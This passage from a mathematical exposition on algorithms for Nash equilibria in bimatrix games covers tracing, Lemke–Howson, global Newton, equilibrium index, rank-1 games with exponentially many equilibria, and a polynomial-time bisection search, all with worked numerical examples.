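Since Ay′ + z₀Aq = A(ty + (1 − t)q), rᵢ measures the gap between row i and the best row against player 1's mixed belief. Player 1 therefore uses only best responses to that belief, as the tracing procedure requires, and the same holds for player 2. At z₀ = 0 only the ordinary equilibrium conditions remain. A ray cannot occur, because the first line bounds the strategies and keeps z₀ between 0 and 1.

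We can replay the first trace of the main example, with p = (1/10, 9/10) and q = (4/5, 1/5). Here Aq = (4/5, 1/5) and B^T p = (−4/5, −1/5). At z₀ = 1, row 1 and column 2 are the best responses, so x′₁ and y′₂ grow as z₀ falls, and the two slacks that are not zero are

r₂ = (8/5)z₀ − 1 and s₁ = (18/5)z₀ − 3.

The first would reach zero at z₀ = 5/8 and the second does so earlier, at z₀ = 5/6. These are the values t = 3/8 and t = 1/6 at which player 1 and player 2 would switch. The whole computation takes three pivots:

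| Variable that enters | What changes | Variable that leaves | z₀ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| y′₂ | z₀ falls, players stay at row 1 and column 2 | s₁ | 5/6 |
| y′₁ | player 2 moves from column 2 to column 1 | y′₂ | 5/6 |
| s₂ | z₀ falls, players stay at row 1 and column 1 | z₀ | 0 |

At the end r₂ = 1 and s₂ = 3, which are the losses from deviating alone whose product decides risk dominance.

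The variable z₀ has no special role in these pivots until it reaches zero. Each entering variable raises or lowers the other basic variables, including z₀, so t can fall along the way. This happened in von Stengel and colleagues' example, where z₀ rose from 9/16 to 60/77.

Van den Elzen and Talman's method follows the beliefs x′ + z₀p and y′ + z₀q instead of the plans x and y. The path of beliefs starts at the prior. Along it, row i always has probability at least z₀pᵢ, and has more only if it is a best response. Each pair of beliefs is therefore an equilibrium of a restricted game in which the players must give every pure strategy a minimum probability proportional to its prior probability.

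In Herings and Peeters's game, with A = [2 1; 1 4] and B = [2 4; 4 0], the beliefs already equal the equilibrium strategies at t = 7/12. The algorithm can stop there, since every pure strategy is a best response to these beliefs and will remain one.

### Lemke–Howson and its labels

The Lemke–Howson algorithm needs no prior. Lloyd Shapley described it in 1974 by attaching labels to strategies. A strategy x of player 1 has the label "row i" if it does not use row i, and the label "column j" if column j is a best response to x. A strategy y of player 2 has a label for each column it does not use and for each row that is a best response to y. A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when every row and every column appears among its labels, because a missing label belongs to a row or column that a player uses even though it is not a best response.

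The algorithm starts from an artificial pair in which x and y are zero vectors. They are not strategies, but since they use nothing, they carry all the labels. We then choose one label and allow it to be missing. If we drop row 1 in Herings and Peeters' game, the path is:

| Step | x | Labels of x | y | Labels of y | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | row 1, row 2 | (0, 0) | column 1, column 2 | none |
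| 1 | (1, 0) | row 2, column 2 | (0, 0) | column 1, column 2 | column 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | row 2, column 2 | (0, 1) | column 1, row 2 | row 2 |
| 3 | (2/3, 1/3) | column 1, column 2 | (0, 1) | column 1, row 2 | column 1 |
| 4 | (2/3, 1/3) | column 1, column 2 | (3/4, 1/4) | row 1, row 2 | none |

In the first step, x drops the label row 1, moves to row 1 and picks up the label column 2, the best response to row 1. Both x and y now have the label column 2, so y can drop it. It moves to column 2 and picks up the label row 2. In each later step, the vector that did not just move drops the duplicate label and moves along an edge that keeps its other labels. At the end of step 4, y picks up the missing label, row 1, and the pair is the game's only equilibrium.

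In a nondegenerate game, the next step is always unique. A pair missing the chosen label has exactly one duplicate label, which can be dropped from x or from y. This gives two edges, and the algorithm arrives by one and leaves by the other. A pair with all labels has only one edge along which the chosen label is missing. Herings and Peeters compare this to a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. Someone who enters and never turns back cannot enter a room twice, because that would take a third door, so they must end up in a room with one door.

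The Lemke–Howson paths also give a proof that nondegenerate bimatrix games have an odd number of equilibria. For a fixed missing label, the ends of the paths are the equilibria and the artificial pair. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. The artificial pair is the only end that is not an equilibrium, so the number of equilibria is odd.

Algebraically, a label stands for a variable that is zero because it is outside the basis. With row 1 as the missing label, x₁ and r₁ are both in the basis, and the algorithm stops when one of them leaves.

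### A bonus that shrinks to zero

While row 1 is the missing label, player 1 plays it even though it earns less than the best row. Von Stengel's 1999 survey interprets the shortfall r₁ as a subsidy β that, if paid to player 1 for playing row 1, would make the strategy pair an equilibrium. The Lemke–Howson path is therefore a path of equilibria of subsidized games, and the subsidy is zero at the end.

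In Herings and Peeters' game, player 1 earns 1 from row 1 and 4 from row 2 when player 2 plays column 2, so (row 1, column 2) is an equilibrium for any bonus of at least 3. When the bonus falls to 3, player 1 becomes indifferent, and x moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3), where player 2 becomes indifferent too. Then y moves from column 2 towards column 1. Player 1 stays indifferent only if 2y₁ + y₂ + β = y₁ + 4y₂, so β = 3 − 4y₁, and the bonus falls from 3 to 0 as y₁ rises from 0 to 3/4. These are steps 3 and 4 in the table.

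The bonus also plays the role of Lemke's extra variable z₀, and the only nonzero entry of the column d is in the inequality for row 1.

Herings and Peeters describe another family of games that gives the same path of strategy pairs. These games have no bonus, but player 1 must play row 1 with probability at least 1 − t. As t grows from 0 to 1/3, x moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3). Then t stays at 1/3 while y moves to (3/4, 1/4), after which the strategies stay the same as t grows to 1. The minimum probability changes while x moves, whereas the bonus changes while y moves.

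Lemke–Howson requires one player to play one pure strategy with at least a minimum probability and leaves the other player unrestricted, whereas tracing restricts both players.

Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*, concludes that the two algorithms differ substantially. A game with two rows and three columns is enough to separate them, even when they start from the same pair of pure strategies. Let

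A = [0 1 0; 2 0 2] and B = [3 2 0; 0 3 5].

Player 1 prefers row 2 unless the probability of column 2 is above 2/3. Player 2's best response is column 1 if the probability of row 2 is below 1/4, column 2 if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and column 3 if it is above 1/2.

If we drop the label of row 1, Lemke–Howson goes to row 1 and then to column 1, the best response to row 1. Player 1 now prefers row 2, so x moves to (3/4, 1/4), where columns 1 and 2 are equally good. Next, y moves from column 1 towards column 2 until column 2 has probability 2/3, which makes row 1 also a best response. The algorithm stops at the mixed equilibrium with x = (3/4, 1/4) and y = (1/3, 2/3, 0).

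With row 1 and column 1 as the prior, the tracing procedure starts with player 1 planning row 2 and player 2 planning column 1. Row 2 has probability t in player 2's belief, and player 2 moves to column 2 when t reaches 1/4. Column 2 then has a probability of only 1/4 in player 1's belief, because the prior still has a weight of 3/4, so player 1 stays with row 2. At t = 1/2 player 2 moves to column 3, before player 1 has a reason to change, and the path ends at (row 2, column 3). Lemke–Howson stopped earlier because player 2 could shift as much probability to column 2 as needed.

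### When the computed equilibrium is perfect

Tracing ends at a perfect equilibrium if the prior gives every pure strategy positive probability, because the weight that remains on the prior near t = 1 acts like small errors. The prior determines the relative sizes of these errors.

Perfection matters only in degenerate games, because every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is perfect. A game from von Stengel's 1999 survey, with A = [2 1; 1 1] and B = [1 1; 1 2], has equilibria that are not perfect. Row 1 is never worse than row 2 and is better against column 1, and column 2 is never worse than column 1 and is better against row 2. Every strategy pair in which player 1 plays row 1 or player 2 plays column 2 is an equilibrium. Only (row 1, column 2) is perfect, because if both players make mistakes, however small the probability, player 1 strictly prefers row 1 and player 2 strictly prefers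 column 2.

If the prior gives every strategy positive probability, both players strictly prefer their perfect equilibrium strategies for all t below 1, and tracing ends at that equilibrium. If the prior puts probability 1 on row 1, player 2 is indifferent from the start, and the path may lead to (row 1, column 1). The same tie arises in Lemke–Howson when we drop row 1, and the wrong pivot makes the algorithm stop at (row 1, column 1). Von Stengel proves that Lemke–Howson also ends at a perfect equilibrium if we break ties with a lexicographic rule, which imitates tiny errors of very different sizes.

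Games described by a tree of moves are nearly always degenerate, even with random payoffs, because choices in parts of the tree that play never reaches don't affect the payoffs. Von Stengel and colleagues designed their version of Lemke's algorithm for such games. The equilibrium it finds is perfect in the payoff table for the players' complete plans, but it need not be perfect under the stricter definition that treats each decision in the tree separately.

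### Why such paths exist

The methods so far all deform an easy problem into a hard one. Browder's theorem guarantees that a connection between the two exists, and it also underlies the proof that a tracing path exists. The theorem applies to a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set S in a finite-dimensional space and a continuous function H that maps each pair (t, s), with t in [0, 1] and s in S, to a point of S. The pairs with s = H(t, s) then contain a connected set that reaches from t = 0 to t = 1. For games, S is the set of all strategy pairs, and Mas-Colell's extension of the theorem allows best responses to replace H.

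To use the theorem, we choose a family of games that starts with one whose equilibrium is obvious and ends with the game we want to solve. At t = 0, Lemke–Howson uses a large bonus or a large minimum probability, while the tracing procedure uses players who respond only to the prior. Herings and Peeters describe another family, due to McKelvey and Palfrey, that starts with players who choose at random and makes their mistakes gradually rarer. The equilibrium it selects can change if we multiply one player's payoffs by a constant.

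Browder's theorem gives no method for following the connected set, and t need not increase along it. The set can also branch. In regular cases, however, the solutions form separate curves and loops, as they do for the tracing procedure, and the curve that starts from a unique solution at t = 0 must end at t = 1.

With three or more players, a payoff contains products of several players' probabilities, so the paths are curved and pivoting cannot follow them exactly. Programs then either take small steps and correct them, or follow a piecewise linear approximation of the problem exactly. Curved pieces can also occur with two players. *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (2025) extends the Lemke–Howson paths to games whose strategies are matrices instead of lists of probabilities. The pattern of complementary pairs still changes at only finitely many points on these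 paths, but the pieces between those points are curved.

### Lines through the space of games

Lemke–Howson adds a bonus to the payoff of one pure strategy. Govindan and Wilson's global Newton method, published in 2003, can add a bonus to every pure strategy. We choose a vector g of bonuses for the rows and a vector h for the columns and multiply both by a number κ. If κ is very large, the bonuses outweigh the other payoffs, and each player plays the strategy with the largest bonus. The method starts from this equilibrium and follows the path back to κ = 0. If only one bonus is positive, the path is the Lemke–Howson path.

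The tracing procedure is also a special case, as Balthasar (2008), in *Equilibrium Tracing in Bimatrix Games*, proves. For two players, this takes one line. In the game at t, the payoffs of the rows are A(ty + (1 − t)q). Dividing by t changes no comparison between rows and gives

Ay + κAq, with κ = (1 − t)/t.

The same division turns player 2's payoffs into B^T x + κB^T p. Tracing therefore gives each strategy a bonus proportional to its payoff against the prior, and κ falls from infinity to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. In the main example, player 2 switches at t = 1/6, where κ = 5. The bonuses for the columns are then −4 and −1, and both columns have a total payoff of −3 against row 1. Balthasar proves the result for any number of players.

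The global Newton method is based on the structure theorem of Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), which states that the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria is a continuously deformed copy of the space of games. We can check this for the family of games in which A and B are fixed and only the bonuses vary. We define the score of row i as its probability plus its payoff, xᵢ + (Ay)ᵢ + gᵢ, and the scores of the columns in the same way.

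The scores determine both the equilibrium and the bonuses. At an equilibrium, a row in use has payoff u, so its score exceeds u by xᵢ, while the score of an unused row is at most u. We can therefore find u by choosing the number for which the amounts by which scores exceed it add up to 1. These amounts are the probabilities. Once we know x and y, subtracting the probabilities and payoffs from the scores gives the bonuses. Conversely, every list of scores produces an equilibrium for some bonuses.

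In the main example without bonuses, the rows' scores at the mixed equilibrium are (3/4, 5/4). Subtracting u = 1/2 from each gives x = (1/4, 3/4). At (row 1, column 1), the scores are (2, 0) and u = 1. Each of the game's three equilibria has a different list of scores.

The set of games paired with their equilibria is thus like a sheet that lies over the space of games and folds over itself where a game has several equilibria. Far away in most directions the sheet has a single layer, and we can follow it from there along a line of bonuses to the game we want to solve. The program *gambit-gnm*, part of the open-source game theory package Gambit, implements this. It takes 100 steps by default in each region where the supports stay the same, and it corrects accumulated errors at regular intervals with a local Newton step.

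### The index

A path can continue after the bonus reaches zero. In the main example, suppose player 1 receives a bonus β for row 1, and β starts high. The pair (row 1, column 1) is an equilibrium for all β down to −1, so the path first passes through β = 0 there. At β = −1, x moves from (1, 0) to (1/4, 3/4). Player 2 is then indifferent, and y moves from column 1 to column 2. During this move β = 1 − 2y₁, so the bonus rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at the mixed equilibrium, where y = (1/2, 1/2). At β = 1, x moves on to row 2. Then β falls again and passes through 0 at (row 2, column 2).

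The path meets all three equilibria, with the bonus β falling at the two pure ones and rising at the mixed one. An equilibrium has index +1 if β is falling there and −1 if it is rising. A different bonus may give a different path, but the index of each equilibrium stays the same.

Von Stengel (2021) defines the index without any path, by the sign of a determinant that contains the inequalities that hold with equality at the equilibrium, in the order of their labels. For an equilibrium in which both players use k pure strategies, and payoffs shifted so that best responses always earn a positive amount, the index is

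(−1)^(k+1) × the sign of det A′ · det B′,

where A′ and B′ are the parts of A and B that belong to the strategies in use. Pure equilibria therefore always have index +1. For the mixed equilibrium of the main example, we add 3 to player 2's payoffs, which gives B = [4 1; 2 3] with determinant 10. The determinant of A is 1, so the index is −1. In Herings and Peeters' game the determinants are 7 and −16, and the only equilibrium has index +1.

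Von Stengel proves that the ends of a Lemke–Howson path have opposite indices by tracking the sign of a determinant from pivot to pivot. Each pivot replaces one inequality and changes the sign. If the new inequality has a duplicate label, it takes the place of the old one with that label, which swaps two columns and changes the sign back. The next pivot changes it again. At the end, the new inequality has the missing label, so no swap follows and the sign is the opposite of the one at the start.

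By convention, the artificial pair has index −1, so Lemke–Howson always ends at an equilibrium with index +1 when it starts there. Tracing also ends at an equilibrium with index +1. A nondegenerate game with k equilibria of index +1 has k − 1 of index −1, and neither algorithm reaches any of those from its usual starting point.

Von Stengel and colleagues show how to reach equilibria with index −1 as well. Suppose two priors have led to two different equilibria. We keep the first prior, start at the second equilibrium with z₀ = 0, and let z₀ increase. The path from the prior already ends at the first equilibrium, so the new path cannot end there and ends at an equilibrium with index −1. In the main example, with p = (1/10, 9/10) and q = (4/5, 1/5), the new path goes from (row 2, column 2) to the mixed equilibrium, along a curve separate from the one that starts at the prior.

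### What is different about the sweep over λ

The games (A, −A + 1λb^T) also form a line of bonuses, which starts at the zero-sum game (A, −A). The following table therefore compares all four methods:

| Method | Game | Bonus for rows | Bonus for columns | Where the path gives an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemke–Howson with row k dropped | (A, B) | β for row k | none | β = 0 |
| Tracing | (A, B) | κAq | κB^T p | κ = 0 |
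| Global Newton | (A, B) | κg | κh | κ = 0 |
| Sweep over λ | (A, −A) | none | λb | wherever x^T a = λ |

The first three methods normally stop when they reach the game we want to solve, which is a single point on the line. In the sweep, x^T a can equal λ anywhere on the path, so there is no natural place to stop until λ reaches the largest entry of a. By then the sweep has passed every equilibrium.

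This guarantee depends on the zero-sum family, whose equilibria form a single path on which λ never reverses direction. How λ − x^T a changes sign along this path also shows the index of each equilibrium. In the main example, λ − x^T a changes from negative to positive at the two pure equilibria and from positive to negative at the mixed one.

The other methods can also continue past their first solution. *gambit-gnm* does so by default until the parameter reaches −10, and in the main example a bonus for row 1 was enough to find all three equilibria. In larger games, continuing may not find every equilibrium. If each player's largest and smallest bonuses are unique, there is exactly one equilibrium at each far end of the line, and one curve connects the two. Any other equilibria over the line lie on separate closed loops, so following the curve does not reach them.

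## Games built to test what the paths can reach

A user of the Lemke–Howson algorithm chooses which label to drop, and a game with m rows and n columns has m + n labels. Different labels can lead to different equilibria, but V. Aggarwal showed in 1973 that trying them all may not find every equilibrium. Theobald adapted Aggarwal's example to show the same for rank-1 games.

### An equilibrium that no label leads to

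Theobald's game is

A = [−28 −18; −8 −23], B = [10 30; 20 15].

The payoffs add up to [−18 12; 12 −8], which is ab^T with a = (3, −2) and b = (−6, 4). The equilibria are (row 1, column 2), (row 2, column 1) and a mixed one with x = y = (1/5, 4/5). If we drop the label of row 1, the path is very short:

| Step | x | Labels of x | y | Labels of y | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | row 1, row 2 | (0, 0) | column 1, column 2 | none |
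| 1 | (1, 0) | row 2, column 2 | (0, 0) | column 1, column 2 | column 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | row 2, column 2 | (0, 1) | column 1, row 1 | none |

The best response to row 1 is column 2, and the best response to column 2 is row 1, so the algorithm stops after two steps. Dropping column 2 leads to the same pair. Dropping row 2 or column 1 leads to (row 2, column 1). No choice of dropped label leads to the mixed equilibrium.

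The mixed equilibrium has index −1, so no path from the artificial pair ends there. The sweep over λ does reach all three equilibria of Theobald's game, at λ = −2, −1 and 3.

### Starting somewhere else

In Theobald's game, restarting from an equilibrium that the algorithm has already found is enough to reach the missing one. Dropping the label of row 2 at (row 1, column 2) moves x from (1, 0) to (1/5, 4/5), where column 1 becomes as good as column 2. The duplicate label is now column 1, so y moves from (0, 1) to (1/5, 4/5) and picks up row 2, which completes the missing equilibrium.

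Restarting does not always work. Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1974 and credited it to Robert Wilson:

A = [0 3 0; 2 2 0; 3 0 1], B = A^T.

The game is symmetric, and so are its three equilibria. In one, both players choose their third strategy. In the other two, both play (1/3, 2/3, 0) or both play (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Dropping any of the six labels at the artificial pair leads to (row 3, column 3). Paths can be followed in either direction, so dropping any label at (row 3, column 3) leads back to the artificial pair. The two mixed equilibria connect only to each other.

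Changing the dropped label midway does not help either. A pair that lacks exactly one label lies only on the path for that label, so the label can be switched only at an equilibrium or at the artificial pair. The index does not explain why the paths miss the equilibrium (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), because that equilibrium has index +1.

By Theobald's rank lemma, some game of rank 2 has the same equilibria as Wilson's game, and its paths are also disconnected. Theobald left open whether a game of rank 1 can have disconnected paths.

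A different kind of starting point does help in Wilson's game. Van den Elzen and Talman (1991), in *A Procedure for Finding Nash Equilibria in Bi-Matrix Games*, blamed the equilibria that Lemke–Howson misses on its small number of possible starting points. Their own method follows the tracing path, so we can test it with a prior. Take p = (3/10, 2/5, 3/10) for player 1 and q = (1/3, 5/9, 1/9) for player 2. The path then runs as follows:

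- At t = 0, the players choose row 2 and column 2.
- At t = 1/10, player 1 switches to row 1.
- At t = 1/6, player 2 shifts part of the probability to column 3, until row 2 is as good as row 1 again. Both players then mix over two strategies.
- At t = 1/2, row 3 comes into play, followed by column 1. From here on, both players' beliefs equal (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

At t = 1 the strategies equal these beliefs, so the procedure selects the equilibrium that Lemke–Howson cannot reach. Slightly different priors lead to the same equilibrium. The remaining equilibrium, (1/3, 2/3, 0), has index −1. Restarting from (row 3, column 3) with the same prior, as von Stengel and colleagues suggest, leads to this remaining equilibrium.

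But tracing also misses some equilibria. Balthasar proved that in a class of nondegenerate games, there is an equilibrium of index +1 that tracing cannot reach. The simplest example is the coordination game with three strategies, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. Tracing cannot reach the equilibrium in which both play (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), although it has index +1.

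To see why no ordinary prior leads there, suppose player 1 starts with row i and player 2 with column j. If i = j, neither switches. Otherwise, as t grows, player 1 puts more weight on column j and player 2 puts more weight on row i. The first player to become indifferent switches to the other's choice, so the other no longer has a reason to change. Unless there is a tie, tracing therefore ends at a pure equilibrium.

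Restarting Lemke–Howson works in this game. From the equilibrium in which both choose 1, dropping row 2 leads to the equal mixture of 1 and 2, and then dropping row 3 leads to the mixture of all three. So tracing succeeds in Wilson's game but not in the coordination game, while Lemke–Howson with restarts succeeds only in the coordination game.

In the PhD thesis *Games, Fair and Square*, Anand Kumar (2026) tried 100 random priors on a game with six rows, six columns and 75 equilibria. Of the runs, 93 ended at one of two pure equilibria, and the other seven found five more equilibria. Even unlimited random priors could find at most the 38 equilibria of index +1.

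Anand Kumar then used each equilibrium found as a new prior, and the thesis gives the sequence of discoveries that led to each of the 75. Pure equilibria led to few new ones, which makes sense because players who start with a strict pure equilibrium as their prior stay there. If the prior is a mixed equilibrium, the players are indifferent at t = 0, and the path can leave in a direction that a random prior would almost never produce. This is good evidence that restarts help, but they don't guarantee finding every equilibrium, and if the total number is unknown, the user can't tell when the list is complete.

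### As many equilibria as supports

In rank-1 games the sweep over λ does give a complete list, and the cost depends on how long the list can get. Kannan and Theobald had asked whether the number of equilibria of a nondegenerate rank-1 game is at most polynomial in its size. *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* settles this with a single formula. Choose a number p > 2, let B = A^T, and let the entries of A be

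p^(2i) on the diagonal, 2p^(i+j) above it, and 0 below it.

Then A + B = ab^T with aᵢ = pⁱ and bⱼ = 2pʲ, because the entries above and below the diagonal add up to 2p^(i+j) too. For n = 2 and p = 3,

A = [9 54; 0 81], B = [9 0; 54 81], a = (3, 9), b = (6, 18).

Both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium, since 9 > 0, and so is both choosing 2, since 81 > 54. In the mixed equilibrium, 9y₁ + 54y₂ = 81y₂, so y = (3/4, 1/4), and x is the same by symmetry. The game therefore has 2² − 1 = 3 equilibria.

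The general proof compares rows. Suppose player 2 plays a mixed strategy y with support S, and row i is not in S. If S has no column after i, row i pays 0 and cannot be a best response. Otherwise, let t be the first column of S after i. Row t pays more than row i in every column of S from t onwards, because p > 2, and both rows pay 0 in the earlier columns of S. Row i is therefore not a best response, so every pure best response to y is in S. The same holds for player 2, so the two supports in any equilibrium are equal, and the game is nondegenerate.

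It remains to show that every nonempty S gives an equilibrium. Start with the last strategy in S and work backwards. For n = 3 and p = 3, after dividing all payoffs by 9, the matrix is

A = [1 6 18; 0 9 54; 0 0 81].

For S = {1, 2, 3}, we can start with y₃ = 1, so that row 3 earns 81. Row 2 must earn the same, so 9y₂ + 54 = 81 and y₂ = 3. Row 1 must also earn 81, so y₁ + 18 + 18 = 81 and y₁ = 45. Dividing by the total, 49, gives the probabilities (45/49, 3/49, 1/49). The comparison of rows ensures that no probability is negative.

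With the original a = (3, 9, 27), the sweep over λ meets the seven equilibria in this order:

| Support | Strategy of both players | λ |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| {1, 3} | (63/64, 0, 1/64) | 27/8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (45/49, 3/49, 1/49) | 27/7 |
| {1, 2} | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | 9/2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 9 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 3/4, 1/4) | 27/2 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 27 |

The sweep passes through every support, and each support differs from the next by one strategy. Since y is constant on a branch and these equilibria all have different y, no two share a branch. The path therefore has at least 2ⁿ − 1 branches, which is over a billion when each player has 30 strategies.

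This result does not rule out a fast algorithm for finding one equilibrium. It also leaves open the exact maximum number of equilibria. Von Stengel asked in 2012 whether a nondegenerate rank-1 game with n rows and n columns can have more than 2ⁿ equilibria.

For n up to 5, an n × n game of any rank has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, the number that the coordination game has. From n = 6 on, games can have more, and the game with 75 equilibria was the first example. For large n, the best known construction gives about 2.414ⁿ equilibria, and counting corners gives an upper limit of about 2.6ⁿ. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) summarises these results.

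The new results concern games in which one player has few strategies. The maximum number of equilibria is 2n + 1 with 3 rows and n ≥ 5 columns, and 17 with 4 rows and 5 columns. If the number of rows is fixed, the number of equilibria grows only polynomially with the number of columns, so exponential growth requires both players to have many strategies.

### Long paths to a single answer

A path can also be long when there is little to find along it. Katta Murty published linear programs in 1980 with n variables and one parameter λ, whose solution path has 2ⁿ pieces. A program of this kind with two variables is

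minimise 4z₁ + z₂ subject to z₁ ≥ λ − 2, 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ λ − 1, z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0.

Both variables are 0 up to λ = 1. Then z₂ grows alone, because it meets the second constraint with a smaller increase in the objective. At λ = 2 the first constraint forces z₁ to grow too. This helps meet the second constraint, so z₂ shrinks and returns to 0 at λ = 3. After that, only z₁ is positive. The path has then gone through all four combinations of zero and positive variables. With a third variable, the path goes through these four combinations and then repeats them in reverse order with the new variable positive.

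Von Stengel took the idea for the rank-1 game from Murty's example, but found no systematic way to turn one into the other.

The corresponding result for Lemke–Howson came only in the 2000s. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed games with d rows and d columns in which the algorithm needs exponentially many steps whichever label the user drops. Even the shortest path grows by a factor of about 1.43 each time d increases by one. Each game has only one equilibrium, so the number of equilibria does not explain the length of the paths.

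Both players use all their strategies in this equilibrium, so a program that tests supports would find it at once if it began with the full one. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to games with unequal numbers of rows and columns, where testing supports also takes exponential time on average. Savani and von Stengel (2015) later simplified the construction in *Unit Vector Games*, where each column of one player's payoff matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

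"Hard-to-solve" here means hard for these particular methods. The thesis *Nash equilibria, gale strings, and perfect matchings* describes the equilibria of such games as strings of zeros and ones, and turns the search for an equilibrium into a matching problem on a graph, which a computer can solve quickly. Someone who has only the two matrices would first have to recover the structure behind the payoffs to use this shortcut.

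### Payoffs of very different sizes

The structure comes from dual cyclic polytopes, which are flat-sided regions with the most corners possible for their dimension and number of sides. In d dimensions, each side corresponds to a point of the form (s, s², …, s^d). With s = 1, 2, …, 20 and d = 10, the coordinates run from 1 to 20¹⁰, about ten trillion. The payoffs have the same wide range, and they also have to be accurate.

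Ickstadt and colleagues warn that if the payoffs are rounded too much, the game no longer has the predicted number of equilibria, and Lemke–Howson paths no longer have the predicted length. A version of the construction that uses sines and cosines avoids the enormous numbers, but small cases suggest that the number of digits must still grow in proportion to d. Ickstadt and colleagues call these polytopes "numerically brittle" and doubt that they are good practical test cases.

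The rank-1 game also has a large spread of payoffs. With n = 10 and p = 3, its largest payoff is 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, and its smallest positive payoff is 9. But it is much less sensitive to payoff errors. For p = 3, the comparison of rows still works and all 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria remain if every nonzero payoff is off by up to just under 20 percent, as long as the zeros stay zero. The game then no longer has rank 1, because A + B is no longer exactly a product ab^T.

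Rescaling shows where the large numbers come from. Multiplying a column of A by a positive constant changes player 2's equilibrium probabilities but not the supports, and the same is true of the rows of B and player 1. For n = 3 and p = 3, dividing column j of A by 3^(2j) gives

[1 2/3 2/9; 0 1 2/3; 0 0 1].

If we do the same to the rows of B, every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the game looks like a coordination game with some consolation payoffs for player 1 above the diagonal and for player 2 below it. A game can have 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria without extreme payoffs, but this construction uses them to make the rank 1.

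The examples are still valid worst cases, since the number of digits grows only in proportion to n or d and the games remain short to write down. But they are weaker evidence about games that come from data or from an economic model, whose payoffs rarely span ten orders of magnitude or carry dozens of exact digits. Adsul and colleagues compare the hard Lemke–Howson games with the linear programs that Victor Klee and George Minty built in 1972, on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps although it usually works well in practice.

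## Proofs about running time

The path of a rank-1 game can have exponentially many branches, so listing all its equilibria can take exponentially long. Adsul and colleagues find one equilibrium without following the path. They repeatedly halve an interval of λ to locate a point where the path crosses the plane x^T a = λ, and prove that this takes time polynomial in L, the number of bits needed to write down A, a and b.

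### Bisection on λ

The search keeps a lower value λ₁ and an upper value λ₂. For each, it has an equilibrium strategy x of player 1 in the zero-sum game for that λ. Two conditions hold throughout:

- at λ₁, x^T a is at least λ₁,
- at λ₂, x^T a is at most λ₂.

The search starts with λ₁ and λ₂ equal to the smallest and largest entries of a. Both conditions hold there because x^T a is a weighted average of the entries of a. The path of zero-sum equilibria is connected, so it must cross the plane between λ₁ and λ₂.

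Each step solves three or four linear programs:

1. Take the midpoint λ′ and solve player 1's program to get x. Suppose x^T a is at least λ′. Then the path crosses the plane between λ′ and λ₂.
2. Find the optimal partition at λ′, which identifies the piece of the path that the search has landed on.
3. On the part of this piece above λ′, maximise λ − x^T a while keeping it at or below zero. If the maximum is zero, the search has found an equilibrium.
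4. Otherwise, find the largest λ on the piece. This is the next breakpoint, and it becomes the new λ₁.

If x^T a is less than λ′, the search does the same downwards and replaces λ₂.

The rank-1 game with three strategies and seven equilibria has a = (3, 9, 27), so its search starts with the interval from 3 to 27. At λ′ = 15, player 1 plays x = (0, 7/12, 5/12), and x^T a = 33/2. On this branch x^T a = 2λ − 27/2, which grows faster than λ, so raising λ widens the gap between them and the third program stays at 15. The fourth program moves to the end of the branch, at the breakpoint λ = 81/4. At the next midpoint, 189/8, player 1 plays row 3 and x^T a = 27. The third program then moves up to λ = 27, where both players choose strategy 3.

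For p = 3, two such steps are enough for any number of strategies. With 30 strategies, a full sweep would go through a billion branches, while the search looks at two. However, this game happens to be easy for the search, and proving the general guarantee requires a different argument.

Plain bisection, which just moves λ₁ or λ₂ to the midpoint, can run forever if the only crossing is at a breakpoint, because the two ends can approach it from opposite sides without ever landing on the same branch. The third program avoids this by checking the whole rest of the piece, including its end. With plain bisection, each midpoint can also need one more binary digit than the last. Jumping to a breakpoint keeps the number of digits from growing this way, since the length of a breakpoint's description depends only on A and b.

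### Why the search stops in time

The bound on the number of halvings comes from the minimum distance between different breakpoints. Each breakpoint is a coordinate of a corner, so it is part of the solution to a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from A and b. If these are integers, the breakpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a determinant. A k × k determinant with entries of size at most M is at most k! · M^k, which has polynomially many digits. Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart. The number of halvings needed to get below that distance grows with log D, and so with the number of digits in D.

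The breakpoints of the three-strategy game are 51/16, 405/112, 117/28, 27/4, 45/4 and 81/4, and the smallest gap between them is 3/7. The starting interval has length 24. After six halvings, its length is at most 3/8, so it contains at most one breakpoint, and the search takes at most two more steps.

To get polynomial time, Adsul and colleagues also assume a solver that runs in polynomial time and returns corners, because a corner has a short exact description. The simplex method returns corners, but its usual versions are not polynomial in the worst case. In practice the extra programs take little computation. If the game is nondegenerate, one pivot from the current solution solves the third program, and one more solves the fourth.

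The equilibrium that the search finds has no special significance. In the main example, the interval runs from −1 to 2, the first midpoint is the breakpoint 1/2, and the second step finds (row 1, column 1). The search skips the lower half of the interval, which contains the other two equilibria. In a nondegenerate game, the search ends where λ − x^T a changes from negative to positive, so it finds an equilibrium of index +1 unless a midpoint falls exactly on one of index −1.

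### Why halving fails at rank 2

For a game of rank 2, fixing λ leaves a game of rank 1. Bisection can solve that game in polynomial time, so a single step would still take polynomial time. But the rank-1 game can have several equilibria, and the two conditions no longer guarantee a crossing.

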